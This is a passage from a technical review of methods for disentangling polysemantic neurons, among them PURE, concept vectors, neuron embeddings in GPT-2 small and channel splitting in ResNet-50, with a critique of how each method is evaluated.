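PURE separated many of these neurons convincingly. It split one that responds to lipstick and boars into a virtual neuron for each. Neuron #1381 responds to printed letters and to orcas. Another has a cluster for badgers and a cluster for the ketchup and mustard in hot dogs. In other neurons, the two groups are related. One responds to white spots, either on dark round objects or on birds' wings, and it is debatable whether it has one meaning or two. K-means can't settle this because it returns two clusters for any neuron, including neuron #1, which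 responds to chains.

Checking how far apart the clusters are partly avoids this problem. Dreyer and colleagues also used the contribution vectors to pick out neurons whose two clusters were compact and far apart. The chain neuron scores low on this measure, so one can leave it whole.

PURE also tested three, four and five clusters. With more clusters, the distances within clusters generally fell, but the distances between them often fell as well. The paper concludes from this that most neurons are fairly monosemantic. But if a neuron has exactly two meanings, a third cluster has to split one of them, and this also brings clusters closer together. The result suggests that most neurons have few meanings, but not necessarily one.

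Clustering improved the CLIP distances less in ResNet-34 than in ResNet-101, which may mean that ResNet-34 is less polysemantic. This is a little odd if superposition is the main cause of polysemanticity, because ResNet-34 has only 512 neurons in this layer, so its features would be more likely to share neurons. But a smaller network may also detect fewer features. The researchers leave comparisons between networks to future work.

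### Clustering by activations instead

The main competing method came from *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023), published the year before PURE. It also starts from the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, but it describes each image by the activity of the neuron's whole layer. The paper used a late layer of 2,048 neurons in Inception V3, another ImageNet classifier. Averaging each neuron's grid of activations into one number gives a vector of 2,048 values per image.

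The clustering has two stages. The first merges the most similar images into groups, then merges the groups, and stops when the next merge would exceed a chosen distance. The number of groups left is the number of clusters, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The second stage runs k-means with that number, removes outliers and drops any cluster with fewer than five images. The average of each remaining cluster, scaled to length 1, is a concept vector, a direction in the layer that should correspond to one meaning.

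Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images show a net-like pattern. The method found three clusters, discarded the net cluster and kept apples and sports. Removing outliers left only 52 of the 100 images, so the result describes about half of the images the neuron responds to most strongly. Other neurons respond to peacocks and vans, or to toilet rolls and the faces of one breed of dog.

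The user has to choose a stopping distance instead of k. Neuron 1, for example, responds to underwater scenes. With a stopping distance between about 14 and 17, it has one cluster for general scenes such as coral and another for scuba divers, and above 17 these merge. O'Mahony and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the user can decide how fine the concepts should be. They found some polysemanticity in most of the neurons they analysed, whereas Dreyer and colleagues found most neurons fairly monosemantic. The two groups studied different networks, but they also used different standards for what counts as a separate meaning.

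Eight people, three of them experts, tested the concept vectors from the first eight neurons. In four questions, they had to find the image that didn't belong, and all eight answered every question correctly. They also agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. The only objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy".

### Why contributions did better

Dreyer and colleagues compared three ways of clustering each neuron's 100 images, using contribution vectors, the layer's activations, or vectors from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. DINOv2 received the crops directly, and its clusters served as a near-ideal visual sorting. But this method takes a lot of computation, because it requires making the crops and running a second model on them.

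For ResNet-101 with two clusters, contributions separated the clusters better than activations did, as measured by CLIP distances, and nearly as well as DINOv2. Contributions also did better than activations in all three networks for two to five clusters.

A second test used no clustering. For each neuron, the researchers took the top 50 images, which make 1,225 pairs, and measured the distance between the images in each pair by CLIP, by contributions and by activations. Again in all three networks, CLIP distances correlated better with contribution distances than with activation distances. This strengthens the case for contributions because it shows that their advantage doesn't depend on k-means or the choice of k.

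Activations do worse because they register everything in the picture, including things that are irrelevant to the neuron. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of its top images also contain an aeroplane while others contain a boat. Other neurons in the layer respond to the aeroplane or the boat, so the activations for two such images are far apart even though the vegetation neuron responded to the same thing in both. The aeroplane hardly affects the contributions, because the upstream neurons that detect it have little influence on the vegetation neuron. This is the reverse of the earlier sunlight example, where a shared background made two different images look alike.

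Sorting images by activations works poorly mainly when the relevant part of the image is small. It should work better when the object fills the frame, since a close-up of a dog and a plan of a maze activate different neurons throughout the layer.

This suggests a simpler explanation for some of PURE's advantage. CLIP and DINOv2 received only the crops, while the activations came from the full image. Recording activations only at the position where the neuron peaked would have removed much of the irrelevant background without a backward pass. The researchers also ran k-means on all 100 images without the step that removes outliers, so they compared two kinds of vector rather than PURE with the complete method of O'Mahony and colleagues.

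An experiment by Bağcı and colleagues comes closer to the missing comparison. They used a vision transformer, in which each activation belongs to one patch of the image, and built new units from clusters of either raw activations or contributions. The top images of the activation-based units were more alike in the network's own representation, as expected, because the units came from clusters in that representation. The contribution-based units did better on two independent measures. Vision-language models rated their top images as more coherent, and a single concept predicted their activations much more accurately over a wide range of images. The researchers also computed activations differently for the two kinds of unit, so this isn't a clean test either, but it suggests that contributions do more than remove the background.

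### Neurons that PURE split badly

Two clusters are too few for some neurons. Neuron #141, one of the five chosen at random, seems to have three meanings, and so does #1177, whose images remain far apart in CLIP's space even after clustering. With k = 2, at least one of each neuron's virtual neurons must mix meanings. A third cluster might fix both, but using three for every neuron would split some other neurons' meanings unnecessarily.

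Later methods determine the number of clusters from the data. DUNE uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of vectors and leaves outliers unassigned. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced it with k-means, the results were worse on two of their three measures and slightly better on the third, so the choice of algorithm isn't decisive for DUNE.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, from the same institute as PURE, made a similar change for transcoder features in language models. For each text, they list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed significantly. They ignore contributors that appear in only a few texts, and compare the lists by their overlap:

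similarity = (contributors on both lists) / (contributors on either list)

If one text has four contributors and another has five, and they share three, their similarity is 3/6 = 0.5. An algorithm called DBSCAN then finds the dense groups, again without a preset number of groups. The researchers also sample 100 texts from the feature's whole range of activations instead of taking the top 100, so they include meanings that activate it only weakly, which PURE would miss. But Golimblevskaia and colleagues think studying the strongest examples is sensible for ordinary neurons, whose weaker responses are often noisy.

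Choosing k automatically may not help with another kind of failure. Many of the top images for neuron #614 are lacewings, a type of insect, and many of those for #1055 are buckeyes. Dreyer and colleagues found that, for both neurons, images of the same class had extremely similar contribution vectors. Those images formed one cluster, and all the others went into the second, whatever they showed. Splitting #614 this way would produce a lacewing neuron and a miscellaneous neuron, and we would learn little about the second.

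Activations failed on the same two neurons, as well as on #143 (custard apples) and #385 (shoji, Japanese paper screens). They also failed on #1147, for the opposite reason. Nearly all its top images come from different classes, so no two have very similar activations and the clusters are mostly noise.

The layer below the penultimate one is close to the output, where many neurons are tied to particular classes. If a dozen upstream neurons all respond to lacewings, they will make nearly identical contributions for two lacewing photographs, even if the neuron being studied responds only to the veins on the wings. Tracing further back might show that veined wings and veined leaves share the same line detectors. Dreyer and colleagues list clustering by complete circuits as future work.

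### Dog ears, windmills and the limits of CLIP

CLIP and PURE group some neurons' images differently, and PURE isn't always wrong when they do. Neuron #271 responds to toy windmills and dogs, apparently because it detects triangles, which occur in both windmill blades and dogs' ears. If so, the neuron has one meaning and shouldn't be split. Yet CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate clusters, which would normally be good evidence of two meanings.

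Something similar happens with #1032, which seems to respond to lines spreading out from a centre, but CLIP groups the neuron's images by the kind of object in them. Such images can have similar contributions even when their CLIP vectors are far apart. Dreyer and colleagues accept that this is a drawback of evaluating with CLIP, and ask whether one should separate images that look different to a viewer or images that the network treats differently.

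To understand a neuron, we have to use the second. The label "triangles" would lead someone to predict that #271 responds to a shark's fin or a slice of pizza, and "dogs and windmills" would not. CLIP is good at recognising what a picture shows, but a neuron may respond to a shape, a texture or an arrangement of lines that many different objects share. Golimblevskaia and colleagues cluster by circuit for a related reason, that comparing images by meaning leaves out the mechanism that caused the activation.

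This casts doubt on some of the numbers above. The few hundred ResNet-50 neurons counted as polysemantic are those whose images CLIP sorts into two distinct groups. Neuron #271 fits that description, and some of the others may also be detectors of abstract shapes. The comparison between contributions and activations is probably more reliable, since CLIP scored both, but a method that correctly kept the windmills and dog ears together would score lower for doing so. DINOv2's near-ideal score doesn't remove this doubt, because DINOv2 also sorts images by how they look.

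Replacing CLIP with people might not help. In the test that O'Mahony and colleagues used, participants look for the image that doesn't belong. If they saw a windmill among four dogs, nearly everyone would choose the windmill, and for #271 they would be wrong. The perfect score in that test shows that people can easily tell the groups apart by eye, not that the neuron treats them as different things.

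The same goes for the dispute over cat faces and car fronts. Clustering CLIP vectors would probably suggest two meanings, because cats and cars are very different, but this would not be evidence for or against Cammarata's claim that the neuron responds to a V-shape.

Contributions are better evidence, but they can't settle every case. PURE might well split InceptionV1's dog-head neuron in two because left-facing and right-facing heads reach it by separate pathways, even though most people would say the neuron has one meaning. For #271, one could test the triangle explanation by setting to zero the upstream neurons that contribute most to its response to dog ears, then checking whether its response to windmills also falls. If it did, that would support the explanation without relying on how people or other models group the pictures. Dreyer and colleagues don't report such a test.

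### What one can't do with a virtual neuron

Virtual neurons can't be edited or visualised by optimisation, because they are labels for a neuron's responses rather than components of the network. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that PURE can classify which concept is active, but feature visualisation becomes difficult or impossible.

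Feature visualisation starts with an image, often random noise, and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Suppose one tried this with the virtual neuron for the dog half of the dog-and-maze neuron. As long as the image stays on the dog side of the boundary, the virtual neuron has the same activation as the original neuron, so adding parallel walls raises it just as well as adding fur. The walls would lower the activation only when they pushed the image across the boundary, where the virtual neuron switches off abruptly, which gives the optimiser no gradient to follow. One could add a penalty for moving away from the dog centre, but then the picture would depend on the penalty as well as on the neuron.

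Editing the neuron has the same problem. Making the network ignore mazes would require silencing the maze half and leaving the dog half working, but the two halves share one set of incoming weights and one output, so changing either changes both. The nearest substitute would be a rule outside the network that computed the contribution vector for every image and zeroed the whole neuron whenever that vector was closer to the maze centre. The rule would need a backward pass for every image, and on a picture of a dog in a maze it would either remove the dog signal too or do nothing.

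Bağcı and colleagues make the same criticism of the method that clusters activations, but it applies less well to that method. A concept vector is a direction, so the strength of a concept in an image is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, and one can optimise an image to increase it. O'Mahony and colleagues optimised images for neuron 35 and for its apple and sports vectors. The neuron's image was unrecognisable, but the apple image had round shapes with a hollow for the stem, and the sports image had large green areas like playing fields. However, these vectors combine activity from the whole layer, so their images show what the layer represents about apples and sports, not how neuron 35 detects them.

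## Neuron embeddings: sorting the texts that activate neurons in GPT-2

PURE's approach to images also works with text, and it doesn't need a backward pass for language-model neurons. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers and about 37,000 neurons. Foote presented the work at a workshop in the same year as PURE and doesn't cite PURE, so Foote may well have arrived at the idea independently.

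### From a text to a cluster

Let h be the vector that a neuron receives for one token and w the neuron's input weights. In GPT-2 small, each has 768 entries. Foote multiplies them entry by entry:

e = (w₁h₁, w₂h₂, …, w₇₆₈h₇₆₈)

The result is called a neuron embedding, and it is the same as the contribution vector. PURE computes this vector from gradients, but here one multiplication is enough because a forward pass gives h and the weights are known.

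Foote uses only the token that activates the neuron most in each text. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so h contains information that attention copied from earlier words but none from later words. The token "bank" therefore has a different h after "river" than after "savings".

The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their neuron embeddings. This distance doesn't depend on the length of the vectors, so it avoids the problem faint images can cause for PURE.

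Hierarchical clustering then groups the texts, with a stopping threshold of 0.5. This is also the first stage of O'Mahony and colleagues' method for images. Suppose texts A and B are 0.1 apart, C and D are 0.2 apart, and the distances from A and B to C and D are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A merges with B, and C with D. The two pairs are 0.55 apart on average, so they stay separate and the neuron has two clusters. A threshold of 0.6 would merge them into one cluster.

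Foote calls the final groups feature clusters. A neuron can have a single cluster, which isn't possible in PURE with k = 2. Like PURE's virtual neurons, feature clusters are only labels for a neuron's responses.

### Why the strongest examples weren't enough

Foote ran GPT-2 on 10,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For each neuron, Foote kept the first 100 texts that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum activation. The maximum came from Neuroscope, a public website with records of the neurons' activations on a much larger dataset. The process took a few hours on one GPU, using basic code that Foote thinks could be much faster.

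PURE takes the 100 strongest examples, which Foote deliberately avoided doing. A neuron's strongest examples often suggest one simple explanation that doesn't cover its behaviour on weaker examples. Suppose 300 texts pass the threshold. 200 have one meaning and activate the neuron to about 95% of its maximum, and the other 100 have a second meaning and activate it to about 80%. The top 100 would all have the first meaning, whereas the first 100 in dataset order would include about 33 with the second.

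This still misses any meaning that never activates the neuron above 75% of its maximum. It may also leave some neurons with very few examples. If a neuron reached its maximum on a rare kind of text in Neuroscope's larger dataset, 10,000 web pages might contain hardly any text that activates it nearly as strongly. Sampling the whole range of activations, as Golimblevskaia and colleagues do for transcoder features, would avoid both problems but might include noisier examples.

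### Six clusters, and a behaviour that is easy to miss

One neuron in layer 7 has six clusters. Foote finds a distinct behaviour in each, and texts that express the same idea in different words fall in the same cluster. Two of the clusters concern numbers of events and are close together in the hierarchy of merges, so a slightly higher threshold might have joined them.

A neuron with six clusters therefore doesn't necessarily have six unrelated meanings. Foote reports that neurons with several related behaviours are quite common in GPT-2 small. Determining whether a neuron is polysemantic in the strict sense requires checking how far apart its clusters are, as well as how many there are.

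Within each cluster, the first texts to merge were very similar and had the same key token, as expected, because h contains information about the token itself. Some clusters could therefore reflect a shared word more than a shared meaning, especially since there is evidence that many neurons encode the form of a word.

Another neuron has a main behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the main behaviour outnumber the rest almost 50 to 1. A person reading a small sample of the examples would probably miss the rare behaviour and conclude that the neuron has one meaning. If the rare behaviour accounts for 2% of the examples, a random sample of 20 has about a 67% chance of containing none of it. Clustering reveals the rare behaviour without anyone having to read all the examples.

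But Foote kept at most 100 examples per neuron, so a ratio of almost 50 to 1 leaves only one or two examples of the rare behaviour, which is very little evidence for a second meaning. Hierarchical clustering puts any sufficiently unusual text in its own cluster, whether it reflects a real behaviour or a fluke. The image method of O'Mahony and colleagues drops very small clusters, so it would have discarded this one.

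One can test for the rare behaviour by writing new texts that should trigger it and checking whether the neuron activates. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) includes a test of this kind. It divides a neuron's weights into "channels", each with its own list of vocabulary tokens and a description. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. On one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, the first set produced significantly higher activations than the second for all four of the channels shown. The same test would suit feature clusters and be most useful for the smallest ones.

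### Whether multiplying by the weights helps

One could also cluster the texts by h alone, without the weights. This is the language-model version of clustering by activations instead of contributions. Foote tried both across all the neurons in GPT-2 small and compared the median distances:

| Vectors clustered | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| h alone | 0.31 | 0.63 |
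| Neuron embeddings (h times the weights) | 0.21 | 0.73 |

With the weights, the clusters are tighter and further apart, which matches the results for images. Foote gives the same explanation, that the weights filter out information that doesn't affect the neuron.

The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The first row gives distances between h vectors and the second gives distances between neuron embeddings, and a distance of 0.21 may not mean the same thing in both spaces. The threshold also produces part of the pattern. Groups merge only if they are at most 0.5 apart on average, so in either space, distances within clusters tend to be below 0.5 and distances between clusters tend to be above it.

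Multiplying by the weights can tighten clusters without sorting the texts any better. In the extreme case of a neuron with only one non-zero weight, every text that excited it would have an embedding with one non-zero entry of the same sign, so all the distances would be 0, whatever the texts were about. Real neurons have many non-zero weights, but when a few are much larger than the rest, the embeddings will be more alike for the same reason.

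A fairer comparison would judge both sets of clusters by a measure that neither method uses, as Dreyer and colleagues did with CLIP. Text clusters could be judged by a separate sentence encoder, or by readers who don't know which method produced which cluster. Foote found fewer mistakes in the clusters made with the weights, especially with faster and simpler clustering algorithms, but describes this as anecdotal.

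### The entries aren't upstream neurons

Each entry of a contribution vector in PURE belongs to an upstream neuron, whereas each entry of a neuron embedding belongs to one of the 768 positions in the vector h. Because many earlier neurons and attention heads write to every position, the entries of a neuron embedding don't identify the components that caused the neuron's activation, although they divide it up exactly.

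This matters because the distances depend on the axes in which one writes h. Take a toy neuron with two inputs and turn the axes by 45 degrees, for the weights and the texts alike:

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron's weights | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Text A: h | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Text B: h | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Text A: neuron embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Text B: neuron embedding | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
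| Distance between the embeddings | 1 | 0 |

The neuron's activation is 1 for both texts in either set of axes, so its behaviour has not changed. But the texts are in different clusters with the first set of axes and in the same cluster with the second. The distance between the h vectors themselves is 1 in both.

Foote argues that neuron embeddings reduce the risk of adding structure that the model doesn't have, because they use only the model's own numbers. The example weakens this argument because the choice of axes also affects the clusters. GPT-2's axes aren't completely arbitrary, since the model multiplies each position by a separate learned factor before the MLP. The clusters also look sensible, so the axes evidently work well enough for some neurons. But there is no obvious reason to expect one position in h to represent one feature.

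Dividing the activation by component instead of by position is one way around the problem. An earlier neuron's or attention head's share of the activation, w·c/r in the notation used for tracing circuits, stays the same when the axes are rotated. A list of these shares would be closer to what PURE clusters, though it takes more computation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues similarly compare lists of contributors to transcoder features.

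### Adding the idea to SAE training

A neuron whose embeddings are close together may have only one meaning. Foote therefore suggests using the average distance between embeddings to measure how polysemantic a neuron or SAE feature is. Foote also tried training an SAE to keep this distance small.

The trial used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Foote trained a small network with 64 hidden neurons, which classified 94.0% of the digits correctly, and then trained SAEs with 512 features on those neurons. Foote added a third penalty to the usual training objective:

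loss = reconstruction error + λ₁ × total activity + λ₂ × sum of distances

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. For each active feature, the program compares the neuron embedding of the current image with the embedding of a running average of earlier images that activated the feature. Each new image makes up 10% of the updated average. The penalty is large when a feature responds to something unlike what it responded to before. It applies only after the first 200 training steps, to give the features time to settle.

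| | Standard SAE | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| Features active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Mean distance between a feature's embeddings | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Features that never activate | 23.8% | 3.7% |

The penalty made the SAE reconstruct the layer's activations less accurately. When the SAE's output replaced the neurons' activations, the network's accuracy fell to 89.4%, compared with 92.5% for the standard SAE. But the penalty also brought the embeddings closer together and led to far fewer dead features, which never activate. Dead features are a common problem in large SAEs, but Foote didn't investigate why the penalty reduced their number.

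The fall in distance from 0.21 to 0.08 isn't independent evidence that the features have fewer meanings, because the penalty reduces distance itself. An SAE could also reduce distance without separating any meanings. If each feature copied one of the 64 neurons, it would have a single non-zero weight and all its distances would be 0, but it would still have every meaning of the neuron it copied.

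Foote doesn't report that this happened, and suggests instead that the features became broader. The typical feature responded to 32 test images, up from 7. One feature responds to strokes across the middle of the image and makes the network more likely to answer 9, 6 or 4, which could reasonably count as one meaning. Foote tentatively found the new features easier to interpret, but presents the trial as early work on a toy model and doesn't know whether the results would carry over to larger models.

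### Missing tests and later work

Foote does not report testing the clusters by changing the network, such as by removing the parts of h that contribute most to one cluster and checking whether the neuron still responds to texts in the other clusters. Foote also did not test whether people agree with the clusters, for example with the odd-one-out questions O'Mahony and colleagues used for images. The method is applied to one neuron at a time, so it can't find features that exist only in the combined activity of several neurons.

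Later work on language-model neurons has mostly grouped texts in other ways. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) groups them using a separate sentence encoder, and *NeuronScope* also clusters embeddings of the text segments. Both methods group texts by meaning, so they share the weakness of grouping images with CLIP.

The closest follow-up is by Bağcı and colleagues, who cluster the same kind of vector in DUNE but credit PURE for the approach. In small language models, they split the entries of an MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside the MLP. The upstream units were therefore actual neurons, which avoids the problem with the axes.

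In one layer of Gemma 3 270M, splitting neurons into subunits raised the score for how well automatic descriptions predict activity from 62.1 to 75.9. But when a language model had to pick the odd passage out of five, it was right only 20.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. That test counted even weak responses as activations. When the activating passages had to reach 75% of a subunit's maximum, which was also Foote's cutoff, the figure rose to 38.3%. Clusters of strong responses may therefore be a poor guide to what a language-model neuron does when it responds less strongly.

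## Splitting the channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers

PURE and Foote's method only label a neuron's responses. Hesse and colleagues instead rewire the network so that each meaning has its own channel, or neuron. Their main example is channel #1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers.

### Finding a channel with two meanings

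The search starts from the 1,000 ImageNet classes rather than from a channel's strongest images. For each training image, gradient × activation measures each channel's contribution, within the layer, to the network's score for the correct class. A channel is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total on more than 75% of that class's images. An equal share among 2,048 channels would be about 0.05%, so only channels that contribute heavily to a class pass.

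Any channel that is relevant to two classes is a candidate for splitting. It may detect one feature that the classes share, such as floppy ears in two breeds of dog, or a different feature in each. Hesse and colleagues use the channel's inputs to determine which it does. Like PURE, their method relies on the assumption that different concepts reach a channel through different upstream channels.

For each image, the method computes the channel's contribution vector, summed over all positions in the image. It then averages these vectors over all the training images in each class. If the cosine similarity between two classes' averages is below a threshold γ of 0.5, the method classifies the channel as polysemantic. Channel #1660, the paper's showcase example, scores 0.47 for digital clocks and cauliflowers, just below the threshold.

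A made-up channel with three inputs will serve as an example:

| Upstream channel responds to | Weight | Average contribution, clocks | Average contribution, cauliflowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit digits | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Florets | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Bright patches | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The cosine similarity of the two average vectors is 4/13, or about 0.31, so this channel also counts as polysemantic.

Averaging over a class hides differences between the images in it. If red digits activated the channel in some clock photographs and a dark plastic case activated it in others, the average would mix the two.

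### Three channels in place of one

The split adds a new layer between the layer below and the layer that contains #1660. The new layer has 2,050 channels instead of 2,048 because it has three copies of #1660 and one of every other channel. All three copies start with all of #1660's incoming weights, and the algorithm then deletes some from each.

It treats a connection as serving only cauliflowers if

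ρ × (average contribution for cauliflowers) > (average contribution for clocks)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Swapping the two classes gives the test for connections that serve only clocks. In the miniature, with ρ = 0.5, florets pass the cauliflower test because 1.5 is greater than 0, and digits pass the clock test in the same way. Bright patches pass neither, because 1 is not greater than 2, so they count as shared.

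The clock copy loses the cauliflower-only connections, and the cauliflower copy loses the clock-only ones. The third copy, the residual channel, keeps only the shared connections:

| | Lit digits | Florets | Bright patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channel | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Clock copy | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cauliflower copy | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Residual channel | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock + cauliflower − residual | 3 | 2 | 1 |

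The shared weight is in both the clock copy and the cauliflower copy, so adding them counts it twice. The residual channel feeds into #1660 with a weight of −1, which subtracts the extra count. On an average clock photograph, the original channel's value is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5. The clock copy gives 5, the cauliflower copy 2 and the residual 2, so together they also give 5 + 2 − 2 = 5.

For each split, the algorithm tries different values of ρ on the training images and keeps the one with the highest ratio of on-target to off-target activity, ignoring signs. At ρ = 1, each connection goes to the class with the larger average, except for exact ties, which are shared. Lower values leave more excitatory connections shared.

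The algorithm only copies and deletes existing weights, without retraining the network, and the aim is to leave the outputs identical. A survey by Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, mistakenly describes the new channels as tuned during training, and describes the resulting network only as comparable in performance to the original.

Because the copies are real channels, one can edit them, but the residual complicates this. Suppose someone sets the cauliflower copy to zero to stop the miniature from responding to cauliflowers. The response to the clock photograph also falls, from 5 to 5 − 2 = 3, because the residual still subtracts a shared part that now appears only once. Setting the residual to zero too restores the 5. Hesse and colleagues don't report any edits of this kind.

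### Why the copies must be added before the ReLU

The network has to recombine the three channels before it applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, because ReLU(x + y) does not always equal ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). If x = 5 and y = −2, adding first gives ReLU(3) = 3, whereas applying ReLU first gives 5 + 0 = 5. The two results are equal unless x and y have opposite signs. A copy that has lost some of its excitatory inputs can easily be negative when the other is positive, so giving each copy its own ReLU would change the network's behaviour.

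In ResNet-50, the output of the last convolution in each block is a convenient place to do the addition. This output is a plain weighted sum, so one can split it into parts and add them back together exactly. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the steps that follow the convolution, which are batch normalisation to rescale the output, then the skip connection, and then the ReLU.

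The new channels separate only what the last convolution adds. The skip connection adds the value of channel #1660 from the previous block after the copies have been recombined, so the split doesn't affect that value. If the earlier #1660 also responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, that part of the signal stays mixed.

### How well the copies separate

Hesse and colleagues ran validation photographs of clocks and cauliflowers through the original and modified networks and compared the distributions of activations for channel #1660 and its two copies. On clock photographs, the clock copy's distribution closely matches the original channel's, and the cauliflower copy is mostly inactive. The reverse is true on cauliflower photographs. ImageNet has about 50 validation images per class, so these distributions come from few photographs, but the algorithm hadn't used any of them to choose the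 weights.

They then split every channel in the layer that met the criterion and measured each copy's activation as a percentage of the original channel's. On images of its own class, one copy averaged 114% and the other 125%. The off-target averages were −9% and −21%, and the residual was close to zero.

The paper's text and table differ on which copy each off-target figure belongs to. The table's pairing seems more likely to be correct. If the copies recombine exactly, the on-target percentage plus the off-target percentage, minus the residual, should equal 100% for each class. The table's pairing gives 105% and 104%, while the text's gives 93% and 116%. The paper doesn't explain why neither pairing gives exactly 100%.

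The negative figures, and the ones above 100%, probably come from inhibitory connections. Suppose an upstream channel contributes −1 on clock images and 0 on cauliflower images. Since 0 is greater than −1, the rule assigns the connection only to the cauliflower copy. The clock copy loses an input that lowered its response to clocks, so it responds to them more strongly than the original. The cauliflower copy keeps that input, which pushes its response to clocks below zero. This is reasonable behavior for a cauliflower detector, but it means the copies are not simply the original channel with one meaning removed.

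Inhibition shared by both classes causes a more serious problem for the rule as printed. If an upstream channel contributes −2 for both classes and ρ is 0.5, multiplying either class's contribution by ρ gives −1, which is greater than the other's −2. The connection therefore passes both tests, all three copies lose it, and their sum no longer matches the original. Comparing absolute sizes would prevent this. The paper doesn't discuss the case, and the published code may handle it differently.

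Hesse and colleagues report averages but don't say how many channels met the criterion or how much the results varied between them. They also counted only images on which the channel supplied more than 3% of the class score, since a relative activation means little when the concept is absent. The algorithm deletes connections because they serve the other class, so off-target activity was bound to fall somewhat. It would be useful to run the same procedure on channels that are relevant to two breeds of dog. If those copies separated just as cleanly, the result for clocks and cauliflowers would be less impressive.

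Hesse and colleagues conclude from the residual's tiny activation that it carries very little information and may not need explaining. That is fair for images of the two classes, the only ones they tested. But a channel might also respond to zips, through an upstream zip detector that is silent for clocks and cauliflowers. The detector's average contribution would be 0 for both classes, so the connection would count as shared and all three channels would keep it. A photograph of a zip would then excite the "clock" and "cauliflower" copies equally, and the residual would no longer be near zero.

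### The pictures before and after

Hesse and colleagues visualised the channels with MACO, a method from Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, some coarse and some fine. Each pattern has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. When older methods optimise an image for a large modern network, they put far too much strength into the fine patterns, and the result is hard to recognise. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average for natural photographs and adjusts only the phases.

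For the original #1660, the generated image contains both cauliflower textures and parts of digital clocks. The images for the two copies look much more like one thing each. The photographs that activate the channels most strongly follow the same pattern, with both classes for the original and one class for each copy. (The figure shows six patches from the original's top 16, split evenly between the classes, so it doesn't reveal which class dominates.)

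Faint cauliflower patterns remain in the image for the clock copy. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the two copies still share connections that weren't particularly relevant to either class under the rule. In the miniature, bright patches would excite the clock copy whether they belonged to a clock or a cauliflower. The similarity of 0.47 also means that the two classes' contributions overlap a good deal, so some leakage is unsurprising. Some of the upstream channels may also be polysemantic themselves, in which case deleting whole connections can't separate their meanings.

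Viewers can easily read too much into these pictures, especially if they already know which two objects to look for. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that MACO's images often contain repetitive patterns that are hard to interpret. When MACO generated images for ResNet-50's classes, CLIP named the right class for only 13% of them, compared with 69% for real photographs. In a separate test, 58 people judged how well images generated for inner neurons matched the photographs that activated those neurons, and VITAL's images received about ten times as many high ratings as MACO's.

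VITAL wouldn't necessarily be better evidence here, though. It generates an image whose internal activity resembles that of real photographs chosen for activating the neuron, so the choice of photographs influences the result. MACO uses only the average magnitudes, not photographs of clocks or cauliflowers. If cauliflower texture appears in its image for the clock copy, something in the copy's weights favours it. The pictures agree with the activation measurements, which are stronger evidence, but there is only one worked example.

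### Choosing γ with WordNet

Hesse and colleagues wanted a value of γ that would include as many channels as possible without including those that detect something both classes share. To choose it, they used WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy in which a spaniel is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of animal. The path similarity of two concepts is

similarity = 1 / (1 + number of links on the shortest path between them)

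Two breeds directly under the same category are two links apart, so their similarity is 1/3. Objects as different as a clock and a vegetable are many links apart and score much lower.

The researchers plotted WordNet similarity against the cosine similarity of average contribution vectors for every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel. Almost all the pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity, so the researchers chose 0.5 as the cutoff.

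This is a sensible check that the threshold excludes pairs of dog breeds, but it doesn't show that the remaining channels have two meanings. Most pairs of ImageNet classes are probably far apart in WordNet. WordNet also doesn't describe how things look, so it can't rule out a case like PURE's apparent triangle detector.

Hesse and colleagues use WordNet similarity to approximate similarity of meaning, which they use in turn to approximate visual similarity. They cite Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, who found that categories further apart in meaning tend to look more different. But when the images were cropped to the objects, categories beyond a certain distance all looked about equally different. Deselaers and Ferrari also used a different measure of distance from Hesse and colleagues, one that takes into account how many images each category covers.

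*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) confirmed the general link on a smaller set of photographs and gave a simple exception. An orchid and a sunflower are close in WordNet because both are flowers, but they look quite different. Visual similarity has no agreed definition, which is part of the difficulty. Five ways of measuring it had an average rank correlation of only 0.17 with one another, compared with 0.89 for five measures of similarity in meaning.

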